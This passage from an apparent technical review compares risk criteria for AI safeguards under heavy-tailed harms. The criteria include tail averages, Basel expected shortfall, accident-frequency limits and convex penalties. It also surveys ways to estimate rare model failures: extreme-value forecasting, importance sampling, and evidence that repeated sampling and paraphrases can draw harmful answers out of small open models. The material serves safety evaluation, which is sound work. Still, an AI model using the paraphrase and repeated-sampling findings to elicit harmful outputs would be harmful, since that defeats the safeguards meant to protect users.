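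Nikolakakis, Kalogerias and colleagues (2020) reach a related conclusion in *Quantile Multi-Armed Bandits*, which studies how to find the option with the best quantile by repeated sampling. The number of samples needed depends on the gap between the options' cumulative probabilities near the quantile, and no method can succeed when that gap is zero. The size of the outcomes and the heaviness of the tails have no effect. This helps a company whose harms might have an infinite mean, but the task is easier only because a quantile doesn't measure how severe the worst harms are.

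Excluding rates between 0.5% and 2% would be hard to justify, because the tests are supposed to reveal the rate. It may be easier to argue that harms come in all sizes, so that the quantile moves gradually. With safeguard F and an index of 1.1, raising the frequency of harm from 5% to 5.25% moves the 99% quantile only from 4.3 to 4.5.

Simulations by Guggenberger and colleagues suggest that regret depends heavily on how the old option's outcomes are distributed around the quantile. The simulations covered 18,564 possible outcome distributions for a new option, with 30 tests of it under each, and two versions of the old option whose 10% quantile was one half. Outcomes in the first version were bunched so that a change of one in a million in probability would move the quantile, while those in the second were spread continuously. A rule that followed the data had an average regret of 0.43 in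 the first version and 0.06 in the second. These averages weight every distribution equally, which is arbitrary, and the simulations leave out some of the states that would be worst for the rule.

For the two designs in which every rule ties under their quantile criterion, Guggenberger and colleagues suggest using a rule that minimizes the largest regret in mean outcomes.

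## Tail averages, harm limits and penalties for large losses

A quantile doesn't depend on how bad the cases beyond it are. The mean takes the size of every loss into account, but it doesn't show whether the harm is frequent and small or rare and large. Several other criteria are meant to avoid both problems. The best known is the average loss in the worst cases. Regulators of hazardous facilities often limit the chance of a large accident instead, and some economists average a penalty that grows faster than the loss itself.

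### Averaging the worst cases

The 95% tail average is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. Bank regulators call it expected shortfall, and operations researchers call it conditional value at risk (CVaR). When the filter is weak, it loses $10 million in 99 years out of 100 and $9,010 million in the other. The worst 5% of years are the terrible 1% plus another 4% that are ordinary, so the 95% tail average, in millions of dollars, is

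(0.01 × 9,010 + 0.04 × 10) / 0.05 = 1,810

The filter's 95% quantile is 10. Vetting loses 30 every year, so its quantile and tail average are both 30. The filter is therefore the better choice by the quantile but the worse one by the tail average.

This calculation counts only some of the ordinary years, although they all have the same loss. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) shows how to define the tail average in such cases, which always arise when a company works from a list of scenarios. Under two simpler definitions, averaging only the losses above the quantile gives 9,010, and averaging all losses at or above it gives 100, because that includes every year when none loses less than 10.

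The same two researchers had earlier found a convenient formula, which they published in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*. With lambda as the share of worst cases,

tail average = the smallest value, over all c, of c + E[max(loss - c, 0)] / lambda

One can think of c as money the company holds in reserve. Each dollar in the reserve costs $1, and each dollar of loss beyond it costs 1/lambda, or $20 if lambda is 0.05. An extra dollar in the reserve saves $20 whenever the loss exceeds the reserve, so it is worth adding as long as the chance of that is above 5%. The company therefore stops at the 95% quantile of the loss, which is 10 for the weak filter. The expected cost is then 10 + 0.01 × 9,000 × 20, or 1,810 again.

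The formula lets a company search for the best decision and the best c at the same time. With a finite list of scenarios, the problem is often a linear program, which computers can solve even when it is very large. Rockafellar and Uryasev noted that nobody had an efficient way to minimize a quantile in problems with many variables.

The tail average is also the highest mean loss that can result from multiplying each outcome's probability by up to 1/lambda. For the weak filter, raising the chance of the terrible year from 1% to 20% gives 0.2 × 9,010 + 0.8 × 10 = 1,810. This may suit a company that suspects it has underestimated a catastrophe's probability. But the tail average doesn't account for a catastrophe the company left off its list, because multiplying a probability of zero still gives zero. If lambda is 1, the tail average is the ordinary mean, and as lambda falls towards zero, it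 approaches the largest possible loss.

### Adding losses together

Suppose two independent AI systems each have a 0.8% chance of causing a harm of 100. Each has a 99.2% chance of causing no harm, so its 99% quantile is zero. The chance that neither causes harm is 0.992², or about 98.4%, so the 99% quantile of their total harm is 100. A regulator who required a 99% quantile of zero would approve each system alone but reject the pair, so a company could get around the rule by putting the systems in separate subsidiaries. The 99% tail average is 80 for each system and 100.6 for the two together.

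Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a measure of risk should have. Stated for losses, they are:

- If one loss is at least as large as another in every outcome, its risk is at least as high.
- Adding a certain loss of 1 raises the risk by 1.
- Doubling a loss doubles its risk.
- The risk of two losses together is no higher than the sum of their separate risks.

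A measure with all four properties is coherent. Quantiles have the first three but lack the fourth, subadditivity, as the example of the two AI systems shows. The tail average is coherent as long as mean losses are finite. The mean and the largest possible loss are also coherent, so a company can't use coherence to decide how much weight to give the tail.

Subadditivity is useful when the relationship between failures is unknown. If each of 1,000 deployments has a 99% tail average of at most 26, the tail average of their total is at most 26,000, even if they all fail together. Quantiles can't be added this way, because the total's 99% quantile can exceed the sum of the limits on each deployment's 99% quantile.

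However, the fourth rule is doubtful for losses with infinite means, because splitting exposure between two such losses can be worse than bearing one in full. For two independent Pareto losses with an index of 0.5, the 90% quantile is 100 for each and 399 for their sum. The quantile breaks the rule because 399 is more than 200, but this result is correct, since holding both losses is worse than doubling one of them.

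### The change in banking rules

The largest practical test of these ideas has been in banking. The Basel Committee, where bank supervisors from the main financial centers agree on common standards, used to base capital requirements for trading losses on the 99% quantile, which banks call value at risk. In May 2012 it proposed replacing this with expected shortfall, and it settled on the 97.5% level in its *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2013).

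The Committee's main reason was that value at risk does not capture "tail risk". It also found that the old rule gave banks an incentive to take on such risk. For example, a trader could sell insurance against an event with a 0.9% chance and collect the premiums without raising the 99% quantile.

The Basel Committee chose the 97.5% tail average because it gives broadly similar protection to the old 99% quantile. For a normal distribution, the two are almost identical, at 2.34 and 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. For a Pareto distribution, the 97.5% tail average is about 10% higher than the 99% quantile at a tail index of 3, 63% higher at 1.5 and nearly five times as high at 1.1. The new rule therefore requires much more capital than the old one only when tails are heavy.

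The Basel Committee (2016) issued the final standard in January 2016, and the capital chapter of its *Internal models approach* still requires expected shortfall at the 97.5% level. Banks must calculate it for the market conditions of their worst 12 months in a record going back at least to 2007. For a risk with too little data to model, they use a stress scenario instead, and if the supervisor finds no scenario acceptable, they use the maximum possible loss. An AI developer has no record of catastrophes, so it would probably need the maximum-loss rule more often than a bank does.

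The change has been partial, because banks still use value at risk for the risk that a borrower defaults. Many banks don't use their own models at all, and *FRTB revamp won't restore models to past glory, risk managers say* (Wilkes, 2026) reports that a further reform will probably persuade only a few more trading desks to adopt them.

### Objections to the tail average

When two safeguards both have infinite mean loss, their tail averages are also infinite at every lambda, so the tail average can't rank them.

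Tail averages are also hard to estimate. In a record of 1,000 losses, the 99% tail average is the average of the ten largest. If one of these ten turns out to be 10,000 larger than recorded, the tail average rises by 1,000, while the quantile might not change. In 2010, Rama Cont, Romain Deguest and Giacomo Scandolo showed a general conflict between subadditivity and robustness to this kind of error.

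The Basel Committee predicted that expected shortfall at 97.5% would be more stable than value at risk at 99%, and often less sensitive to extreme observations. This is correct for normally distributed losses, where the expected shortfall estimate from a large sample has about a quarter less variance. But for Pareto losses with an index of 3, it has about twice the variance of the value at risk estimate, and at an index of 2 or below its variance is infinite. Halving the error takes about four times as much data for a quantile such as value at risk, but for a tail average such as expected shortfall it takes about eight times as much at an index of 1.5 and about 2,000 times as much at 1.1.

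A third objection concerns checking forecasts. Forecasters who are penalized for squared error do best to report the mean, and a different penalty makes it best to report a quantile. The statistician Tilmann Gneiting proved in 2011 that no penalty makes it best to report the tail average.

Suppose one system always causes a harm of 100, and another causes a harm of 200 with probability 0.5% and otherwise none. Both have a 99% tail average of 100. If a forecaster faces one of the two and considers them equally likely, the forecast is a mixture in which the harm is 200 with probability 0.25%, 100 with probability 50% and otherwise zero, so its tail average is 125. But a penalty that makes 100 the best report for each system also makes 100, rather than 125, the best report for the mixture, because the expected penalty for the mixture is the average of the expected penalties for the two systems.

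For this reason among others, supervisors still check banks' models against value at risk. The backtesting chapter of the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* requires a bank to count the days in the past year when its loss was above the 99% quantile its model predicted. An accurate model should have two or three such days out of 250. A bank with five or more must hold extra capital, and with ten or more it may lose permission to use the model. A loss just above the quantile and a loss 100 times as large each count as one day. *In-depth introduction*, a Risk.net article on expected shortfall, says that keeping the value-at-risk test alongside expected shortfall looked odd to some people.

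Tobias Fissler and Johanna Ziegel proved in 2016 that a suitable penalty can reward accurate reports of the quantile and the tail average if the forecaster gives both.

Steven Kou, Xianhua Peng and Chris Heyde proposed replacing the average of the worst cases with their median, which they called median shortfall. It is robust, it is finite even when the mean is infinite, and supervisors can backtest it. But the median of the worst 1% of cases is the 99.5% quantile, so it does not measure how large the losses beyond that point are. If the filter's terrible year had a 0.4% chance instead of 1%, the 99% median shortfall would be $10 million and the 99% tail average would be $3,610 million.

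### Halving the frequency or capping the severity

Safeguard F halves the frequency of harm from 10% to 5%, and safeguard T caps each harm at 100. With a tail index of a, their 99% tail averages are

F: 5^(1/a) · a/(a - 1)

T: q + 10 · [q^(1-a) - 100^(1-a)]/(a - 1), where q = 10^(1/a)

| 99% tail average per deployment | F (half the frequency) | T (cap at 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Index 1.5 | 8.8 | 11.9 |
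| Index 1.2 | 22.9 | 21.0 |
| Index 1.1 | 47.5 | 26.1 |

T has a lower tail average than F when the index is below about 1.23, but a lower mean only when it is below about 1.125. F has the lower 99% quantile at any index above about 0.35. At an index of 1.2, a company would therefore choose F by the mean (0.30 against 0.40) or the quantile (3.8 against 6.8), but T by the tail average.

Unlike the quantile, the tail average reflects a tighter cap on T. With an index of 1.1, lowering the cap from 100 to 9 reduces the tail average from 26.1 to about 9. At an index of 0.8, the tail average is infinite for F and about 54 for T.

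The quantile depended heavily on the number of deployments and whether they fail together. At an index of 1.1, neither changes the ranking by tail average. For 1,000 independent deployments, the 99% tail average of the total is roughly 26,000 for F and 850 for T. If one flaw strikes all of them equally, it is 47,500 for F and 26,100 for T. At an index of 1.5, however, the tail average favors F for one deployment and T for 1,000 independent ones, by about 500 to 1,000.

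### Choosing a cut-off

Tail averages can also describe luck in the evaluation. Guggenberger and colleagues mention earlier work that derives treatment rules from CVaR, though without their focus on small samples. For a rule that picks one of two safeguards, let g again be the gap between the losses and e the error probability. If e is at least lambda, every one of the worst cases is an error. If it is smaller, only a share e/lambda of them are. Therefore

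tail average of regret = g × min(1, e/lambda)

This rises gradually, whereas quantile regret jumps from zero to g when e reaches lambda. In the earlier example, B loses 990 more than A in its catastrophic state and 6 less in its good state. The table compares three rules at a lambda of 0.01.

| Rule | Largest mean regret | Largest quantile regret | Largest tail average of regret |
|---|---|---|---|
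| Cut-off 1.75 | 39.7 | 990 | 990 |
| Cut-off 3.09 | 1.83 | 6 | 99 |
| Always A | 6 | 6 | 6 |

With a cut-off of 3.09, the company adopts the catastrophic safeguard in 0.1% of samples. Those samples make up a tenth of the worst 1%, so the tail average is 99. Always keeping A is the best of the three, with a regret that never exceeds 6.

No rule can get below 6. To do so, the company would have to mistakenly keep A in fewer than 1% of samples from the good state, but it would then adopt B in about 10% of samples from the catastrophic state. Cut-offs above about 3.84 tie with always keeping A, so a company that breaks the tie in favor of using its tests can still adopt B after a very good score, though this does not improve its result under the criterion.

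The tail average does depend on the size of the catastrophe. If B lost 1,000,000 in its bad state, only cut-offs above about 5.3 would tie with always keeping A. However, the criterion is extremely cautious here for any small lambda. A rule that uses the tests becomes strictly better than always keeping A only when lambda is above about 0.26, which means averaging over roughly the worst quarter of cases, more than most people would call the tail. The best cut-off is then 2.95, the same as for mean regret.

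The tail average rises gradually with the chance of a catastrophe, which is an advantage when dealing with luck in deployment. In an earlier example, choosing by a small test instead of always using A raised that chance from 0.9% to 1.03%. The 99% quantile jumped from no harm to the full harm of a catastrophe, while the 99% tail average rises only from 90% to 100% of that harm.

### Limits on the chance of large harm

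A regulator could also fix a level of harm x and a probability p and require that

P(harm > x) ≤ p

Requiring the chance of harm above x to be at most p is the same as requiring the (1 - p) quantile of harm to be at most x. If the limit is a 0.5% chance per year of losing more than $1 billion, the weak filter fails because its chance is 1%, and vetting passes. Laws that define an AI catastrophe by a number of deaths or dollars already supply a value for x.

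Such a limit is easy to state, and it makes sense if harm above x would exceed what a company's insurance or a country's hospitals can handle. Checking it requires an estimate of how often harm exceeds x but not of how bad it can get, so it can be checked even when mean harm is infinite. But a safeguard gets no credit for making harms above x less severe. A filter that meets the limit still meets it if the loss in its terrible year rises from $9 billion to $900 billion.

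Industrial safety regulators reduce this problem by setting a limit for every size of accident. They plot F(N), the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least N people, against N, and draw a line that the curve must not cross:

F(N) ≤ C / N^b for every N

A larger exponent b makes the line steeper and treats large accidents more severely. With b = 1, accidents that kill at least 100 people must be ten times rarer than those that kill at least ten. Dutch guidelines for hazardous plants use b = 2 and allow an accident that kills ten or more people once in 100,000 years and one that kills 100 or more once in 10 million years. Britain's Health and Safety Executive has used a single point, treating an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years.

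If the tail index is below the line's steepness, b, the curve must eventually cross the line, however rare accidents are. With b = 2, a Pareto tail with index 1.4, the value found for terrorist attacks, would break the limit unless there is a cap on deaths or the line stops at some size.

The slope of the line also determines whether F or T passes. At an index of 1.1, F passes with a line of 0.08/x, but T fails because it has too many harms below about 9. If the line is 7/x² instead, T passes and F fails because F has too many harms above about 240.

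Andrew Evans and Neville Verlander argued in 1997 that judging accident risks by these lines leads to unreasonable decisions. Suppose the line is F(N) = 0.01/N, which allows accidents that kill at least N people up to 0.01/N times a year. One system has a single possible accident, which kills 100 people and happens 0.00011 times a year. It fails, because the line allows 100 or more deaths only 0.0001 times a year. A second system has accidents at exactly the frequencies the line allows, up to 1,000 deaths. It passes, although it kills about seven times as many people on average and can kill ten times as many at once. The first system is worse only in how often it kills at least N people, where N is between 91 and 100.

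A random choice between two safeguards can also meet the line when neither safeguard does. Suppose one safeguard leads to accidents with ten deaths 0.0015 times a year, and another to accidents with 1,000 deaths 0.000015 times a year. Each frequency is 50% above the line. If the company tosses a coin to choose between them, each kind of accident becomes half as likely, and the combined frequencies are below the line for every number of deaths. A regulator who applied the line to the company's decision rule would have to accept the coin toss, even though they would have to reject a decision to deploy either safeguard for certain.

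Both oddities arise because the verdict depends only on the accident size at which the curve is highest relative to the line, so low frequencies at every other size can't compensate for a small excess at one. Wald's minimax criterion similarly depends only on the worst state.

### Penalties that grow faster than the harm

A company can instead count all sizes of harm but give large ones extra weight, by choosing the safeguard with the lowest value of

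E[f(loss)]

where f is a convex increasing function, so that each additional dollar of loss adds at least as much to the penalty as the dollar before. With f(loss) = loss², a steady loss of 100 a year has a mean penalty of 10,000. The weak filter also loses 100 a year on average, but its mean penalty is 0.99 × 10² + 0.01 × 9,010², or about 812,000. The average of the squares therefore separates two options that the mean treats as equal.

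This criterion has no cut-off beyond which a catastrophe stops counting, and it can't reward randomizing between two bad options. It also never contradicts stochastic dominance if the means are finite, by the theorem about increasing functions that Manski and Tetenov use.

If a company sets the penalty at loss^k and losses have a Pareto tail, the mean penalty is finite only when k is below the tail index. This rules out squared loss at an index of 1.5. At an index of 1.1, the company could use a power of 1.05 but not 1.2. The heavier the tail, the less extra weight the company can give to large losses before every safeguard without a cap on losses gets an infinite mean penalty.

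Even when the penalties are finite, the choice of penalty function can determine the result. For F and T at an index of 1.5, the average of loss^1.25 is lower for F (0.30 against 0.44), but the average of loss^1.4 is lower for T (0.62 against 0.75). The ranking switches at a power of about 1.37, and it is hard to imagine a public debate about whether the right power is above or below that value. A company that uses tail averages also has to choose lambda, but people can at least discuss whether they care about the worst 1% or the worst 5%.

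The result also depends on whether the company applies the penalty before or after averaging over deployments. Squaring each year's loss and then averaging gives the weak filter a penalty of 812,000. If the company first averages good and bad years to get L = 100 and then squares, it gets 10,000, the same as for a steady loss of 100. The penalty then no longer reflects the terrible year.

Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu (2022), in *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret*, apply the penalty after averaging. In their model, as in Manski and Tetenov's, welfare is the mean outcome in a large population, so the penalty is for bad luck in the evaluation. They mainly study the square of regret, because

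mean square regret = (mean regret)² + variance of regret

The usual rule gives everybody whichever treatment did better in the trial, so a single outcome can change the decision for everybody. Suppose a new treatment succeeds 100 times and fails 99 times, each success counts as +1 and each failure as -1, and the old treatment is worth 0. The usual rule gives everybody the new treatment, but if one success had been a failure, it would give the new treatment to nobody. The rule that minimizes the largest mean square regret gives the new treatment to about 54% of people in the first case and 46% in the second.

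In another example, the new treatment is better by 1, and the planner has one measurement of this benefit with a standard deviation of 1.

| | All or nothing | Rule for mean square regret |
|---|---|---|
| Mean regret | 0.159 | 0.209 |
| Mean square regret | 0.159 | 0.113 |
| Chance of regret above 0.95 | 16% | 1.4% |

Under the usual rule, the planner treats nobody when the measurement is negative. This happens in 16% of samples, and the entire benefit is then lost. Under the other rule, the share of people treated rises smoothly with the measurement. Mean regret is about 30% higher under this rule, but the planner very rarely loses almost all of the benefit.

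Kitagawa and colleagues prove that this holds beyond the example. For many nonlinear penalties and common kinds of data, some rule that divides the population does better in every state than any given all-or-nothing cut-off. In their normal model, the best share of people to give the new treatment under mean square regret is the probability, after seeing the data, that the new treatment is better, for someone who initially thought a benefit of a particular size and an equally large harm were equally likely.

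Dividing deployments between safeguards helps less when harm isn't proportional to the share of users affected, as with leaked attack code. Giving the weak filter to 46% of users might then do nearly as much damage as giving it to all of them.

Mean square regret can still help a company that must choose one safeguard. In the example with A and B, the squared regret from an error is 6² = 36 in the good state and 990² = 980,100 in the catastrophic state. The best cut-off is about 4.06, compared with 2.95 for mean regret. With the higher cut-off, the company wrongly rejects B in about 68% of samples from the good state, up from 26%. It wrongly adopts B in about 1 in 40,000 samples from the catastrophic state, down from about 1 in 640. The largest mean square regret is 24 under this rule and 36 if the company always keeps A. This criterion therefore gives the company a positive reason to use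 its test results, unlike the tail average at a lambda of 0.01.

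## What evaluation samples can reveal about rare catastrophes

For every criterion, the company has to estimate numbers from test results and past incidents. Suppose it has records of 50 incidents whose harms follow a Pareto law with a tail index of 1.1. Harms above 100 units make up most of the mean, but each incident has only a 0.63% chance of causing one. The chance that none of the 50 does is 0.9937^50, or about 73%.

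The true mean is 11. The sample average is about 4 in the 73% of samples without a large incident, and averages about 30 in the rest because a few of those samples contain an enormous incident. The company will therefore usually underestimate the mean, with no sign of the error in its sample.

Taleb (2018), in *How Much Data Do You Need?*, asks how many heavy-tailed observations make a sample average as stable as the average of 30 observations from a normal distribution. For a tail index of about 1.14, he estimates more than a billion. His approximation seems too pessimistic. The average error of the sample mean shrinks roughly as n^(1/a - 1), where n is the number of observations and a is the tail index, so by his own definition between one and two million should be enough. At an index of 1.1, the figure is over 100 million, which is more AI incident records than anyone will have.

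### Tests without a failure

Safety tests usually count failures without measuring the harm that would follow. If a safeguard fails each test independently with probability p, it passes n tests in a row with probability (1 - p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

upper bound = 1 - 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

Fifty tests without a failure rule out only failure rates above 5.8%, because at any higher rate, at least 95% of 50-test samples would contain a failure.

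| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed with no failure | Tests needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 4,740 |
| 1 in 1 million | about 3 million | about 4.7 million |

Even a rate of one in a million means about one failure a day for a model that answers a million queries a day.

If no failures occur in testing, the estimated failure rate is zero, which is not useful for assessing rare failures. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites medical researchers who in 1995 urged doctors to report upper bounds on the risk of complications that had not yet occurred. *CORE-RL* (2026) applies the same formula for upper bounds to AI agents. About 45 test episodes without a failure are enough to rule out a failure rate above 5%, at 90% confidence. *CORE-RL* also suggests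 adding tests in stages, and only while early results indicate that the target could still be met.

A clean record can also help decide between two possible failure rates. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* compares a given rate with one half as high, using 520 prompts, the size of a well-known benchmark. If the two rates are 1% and 0.5%, a clean record is about 14 times as likely under the lower one, which is strong evidence. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, it is only 1.3 times as likely. For rates below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 clean prompts cannot double the odds in favor of the lower rate. When failures are this rare, a single failure is more informative than a clean record because it nearly doubles the odds in favor of the higher rate.

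### Quantiles beyond the sample

Estimating a quantile instead of the mean still takes data. If losses vary continuously, the largest of 1/lambda losses is above the (1 - lambda) quantile only about 63% of the time. To be 95% sure that the largest loss is above the quantile, the company needs about 3/lambda losses, which is 299 for the 99% quantile and about 30,000 for the 99.99% quantile. With that many losses, the largest is a 95% confidence upper bound on the quantile for any distribution, even one with an infinite mean.

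With far fewer than 1/lambda losses, the sample probably contains nothing from beyond the quantile, so the company has to assume something about the shape of the tail. Under a Pareto law with index a, the 99.99% quantile is 100^(1/a) times the 99% quantile. This multiplier is 22 at an index of 1.5, 66 at 1.1 and 316 at 0.8. An index estimated from 50 incidents has a standard error of about 0.16 if the true value is 1.1, so the data would typically be compatible with anything from 0.8 to 1.4. The company would then not know whether the multiplier was 27 or 316, or whether the mean was finite. These calculations also assume that the Pareto law is right, which the data on epidemics, for instance, could not establish.

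### Forecasting from near misses

A language model's answers are partly random, so a query that produced a safe answer once may produce a harmful one in the next thousand tries. Jones and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, use this randomness to get more information from each test query than a pass or a fail. Their forecast has five steps.

1. For each of m test queries, measure the probability p that the model's answer shows the unwanted behavior.
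2. Convert p to a score, -log(-log p), which is higher for riskier queries.
3. Rank the scores, and treat the i-th highest as the score that a fraction i/(m + 1) of all queries exceed.
4. Fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, relating each score to the logarithm of its fraction.
5. Extend the line to a fraction of 1/n, where n is the number of queries expected after release, and convert that score back to a probability.

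The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maxima. The far tail of a wide range of distributions approaches one of three shapes, and the points lie on a line when that shape is Gumbel.

In an invented example, the riskiest of 999 test queries has a 1 in 10,000 probability of producing the behavior, and the tenth riskiest has a 1 in a million probability. Sampling one answer to each query would almost certainly not produce the behavior. But if the points for the ten riskiest queries lie on a line, the riskiest of 10,000 queries should have a probability of about 0.2%, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 1.7%.

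Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on requests for dangerous information and compared them with results from larger sets of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all their settings, 34% of forecasts were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a log-normal distribution to all the queries. They also found that the total risk can be high even when no single query is very risky, because many small probabilities add up.

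Accuracy within a factor of ten is good for a forecast this far beyond the data, but an error of that size could easily change which safeguard looks better. The larger sets were at most about a thousand times the size of the test sets. A forecast for a model that answers billions of queries would have to extrapolate much further, and nobody can check it before release.

Schwarzer and Niekum found a setting where the forecasts failed. They took real user prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried.

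They trace such errors to two assumptions. The first is that the tail follows the line all the way out to the size of the deployment, which is false if the scores have a heavier tail, such as a Pareto one. The second is that the test queries include the kinds of query that cause the worst failures. If one such kind makes up 0.3% of queries, a test set of 44 will probably miss it, so the line will describe only the other queries, but a deployment of 891 will almost certainly include it.

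They propose training the model until the forecast works. They repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small test set and a large "deployment" set, forecast the highest scores in the large set from the small one, and adjust the model to reduce the error. The model could become predictable by becoming more dangerous, so their main method uses only adjustments meant to lower a risk score.

| Reduction in squared forecast error | Language model guarding a password | Agent avoiding traps on a grid |
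|---|---|---|
| Correcting the forecast, model unchanged | Less than 6 times | 6 times |
| Training only for safety or performance | Less than 6 times | 15 times |
| Training for an accurate forecast | About 60 times | 14 times |
| Training for an accurate forecast, then correcting it | About 75 times | 52 times |

The training also lowered the worst risk in both settings. A version that changed the model as little as possible cut the error on the toxic prompts to about a third.

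These results suggest that a company could prefer one safeguard to another partly because its worst failures are easier to predict. But the largest model Schwarzer and Niekum trained had 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and they tested it only on the kinds of input it had trained on. The training also requires risk scores for a deployment-sized set of inputs, so it can't reveal kinds of failure missing from that set.

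### Importance sampling

These forecasts depend on knowing each query's failure probability, which takes many samples to measure when it is small. If a query produces a harmful answer 1 time in 10,000, a sample of 500 answers will contain none about 95% of the time. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* reduces the number of samples needed by using importance sampling, which draws answers from an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers more often, then corrects for the alteration.

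If the original model gives an answer x with probability p(x) and the altered copy gives it with probability q(x), a harmful answer counts as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1. The estimate is

sum of p(x)/q(x) over the harmful answers, divided by the number of answers sampled

This is correct on average. The copy produces x with probability q(x), so x contributes q(x) · p(x)/q(x) = p(x), which is its probability under the original model.

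Suppose the copy gives harmful answers half the time, and each of them is 5,000 times as likely as under the original model. A sample of 500 answers then contains about 250 harmful ones, each weighted by 1/5,000. The weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives an estimate of 1 in 10,000 for the original model. The standard error is about 4.5% of the estimate. Sampling directly from the original model would take 5 million answers to reach the same precision. In practice the weights vary a lot from answer to answer, so the reduction in sample size is smaller. In the experiments, importance sampling matched direct estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and it could measure probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 with 500 answers.

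In one study, researchers gave 313 harmful requests to five small models with public weights and had another model judge the answers. When Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B gave only their most likely answer, each answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. With 10,000 answers per request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests and Qwen to 64%. Llama had looked safer than Qwen in samples smaller than about 1,000 answers per request. A company that compared the two models using only a few answers per request could therefore choose Llama, even though it gives harmful answers to more of the requests in heavy use.

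Small changes in wording mattered even more. The researchers had each request paraphrased 25 times, without trying to get around the model's safeguards. For one request, the probability of a harmful answer rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28%. They then used 30% of the paraphrases to predict the worst case among the rest, and the predictions were accurate. This was a fairly easy test because they split the paraphrases at random, so most of the rest were variants of requests already represented in that 30%.

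If the original model sometimes fails in a way that the altered copy hardly ever does, importance sampling will probably miss that failure and the estimate will be too low. The method also requires access to the model's weights and a reliable judge. Schwarzer and Niekum add that deliberately causing many severe failures may be dangerous, even during an evaluation.

### Guarantees that hold with high probability

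A forecast can be wrong by an unknown amount. Some statistical methods instead give an upper limit that is correct with a stated probability, such as 95%, without assuming anything about the shape of the tail. *Quantile Risk Control* (Snell, Zollo and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that covers means, quantiles and tail averages together.

The company sorts the losses from its tests and, for each one, calculates a lower limit on the share of all cases with a loss no higher than that. It sets the limits so that there is a 95% probability that all of them are correct. The limits form a staircase that rises from zero towards 100%, which the company treats as the true distribution. If the limits are correct, this can only overstate how common large losses are, so every quantile, mean or tail average calculated from the staircase is an upper bound.

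With 1,000 tests, the company can be 95% sure that at most about 0.3% of cases are worse than the worst one it saw, but it doesn't know how much worse. The method therefore assigns those cases the largest possible loss. If losses are scores between 0 and 1, this adds only about 0.003 to the bound on the mean. If harm can reach a billion units, it adds about 3 million, and the bound depends mostly on the assumed maximum. If harm has no maximum, the bounds on the mean and on every tail average are infinite, but the bound on the 99% quantile is still finite.

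Even when losses are bounded, the tail is harder to bound than the mean. In an image-recognition experiment by Snell and colleagues, the tightest guaranteed upper bound on the mean loss was 0.055, against an actual mean of 0.048. For the average loss in the worst 10% of cases, the tightest bound was 0.419, about twice the actual 0.207, and the bound from one of the older methods was 0.97.

Comparing ten safeguards at once less than doubles the upper bound on each failure rate. To be 95% sure that all ten bounds hold, a company can allow each a 0.5% chance of error. If a safeguard has no failures in n samples, the upper bound on its failure rate is then about 5.3/n, instead of 3/n for a safeguard evaluated alone. The guarantees also stay valid if a regulator later asks for a different quantile or a tail average.

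Later researchers applied these ideas to language models. *Prompt Risk Control* (2023) uses them to choose the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. In *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) score the toxicity of answers automatically, then use a sample of human ratings to set a cut-off for that score. The cut-off is chosen to limit the average human-rated toxicity of the worst answers below it. The model declines to answer if nothing it generates is below the cut-off. With enough ratings, the limit holds with approximately the stated probability however poor the automatic score is, though the model declines more often when the score is poor. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) adjusts the model as well as the cut-off.

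All three assume that future cases resemble the test cases. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference*, drop this assumption, so their guarantee holds even if an opponent picks each case. Their method observes every loss after release and tightens or loosens the safeguard in response. Over T rounds, the tail average exceeds its target by at most a constant divided by the square root of T. For the worst 5% of cases, this bound takes more than a million rounds to fall below a tenth of the largest possible loss, though the actual excess may be much smaller. The method could work for toxic comments, but it does not help with a catastrophe that the company must not let happen even once.

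### Certified decisions

Besides estimating its risk, a company has to decide whether its evidence is good enough to give up a safe option. Andrews and Chen (2025), in *Certified Decisions*, study an analyst who recommends an action and attaches a certificate, an upper bound R on the loss from that action. The decision maker has a default option with a known loss C, and accepts the recommendation only if R is at most C.

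With a P-certificate, the loss stays at or below R with a probability of at least 1 - alpha. Suppose losses can't exceed a maximum M. The company then accepts a worse option than the default in at most a share alpha of samples, and loses at most M - C more when it does. Its mean loss is therefore at most

C + alpha · (M - C)

In the earlier example, safeguard A always loses $10 million, so it can serve as the default. B loses $4 million if it is good and $1 billion if it is catastrophic. If alpha is 5%, the analyst can certify B whenever its test score is above 1.645, because a catastrophic B would score that high only 5% of the time. The mean loss is then at most 10 + 0.05 × 990, or about $60 million. If a catastrophic B would lose $1 trillion instead, the analyst could still certify it at the same score, but the limit on mean loss would rise to about $50 billion. Like a quantile, a P-certificate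 does not depend on how large the loss is when the bound fails, so the company has to lower alpha itself as the possible catastrophe grows.

E-certificates do this automatically. They require that the ratio of the loss to R, averaged over evaluation samples, be at most 1 in every state:

E[L/R] ≤ 1

If the company accepts only when R is at most C, its mean loss is at most 2C, even if losses have no maximum. A large loss with a small R would make the ratio enormous, so the analyst can certify a potentially catastrophic option only if a misleading result is extremely unlikely.

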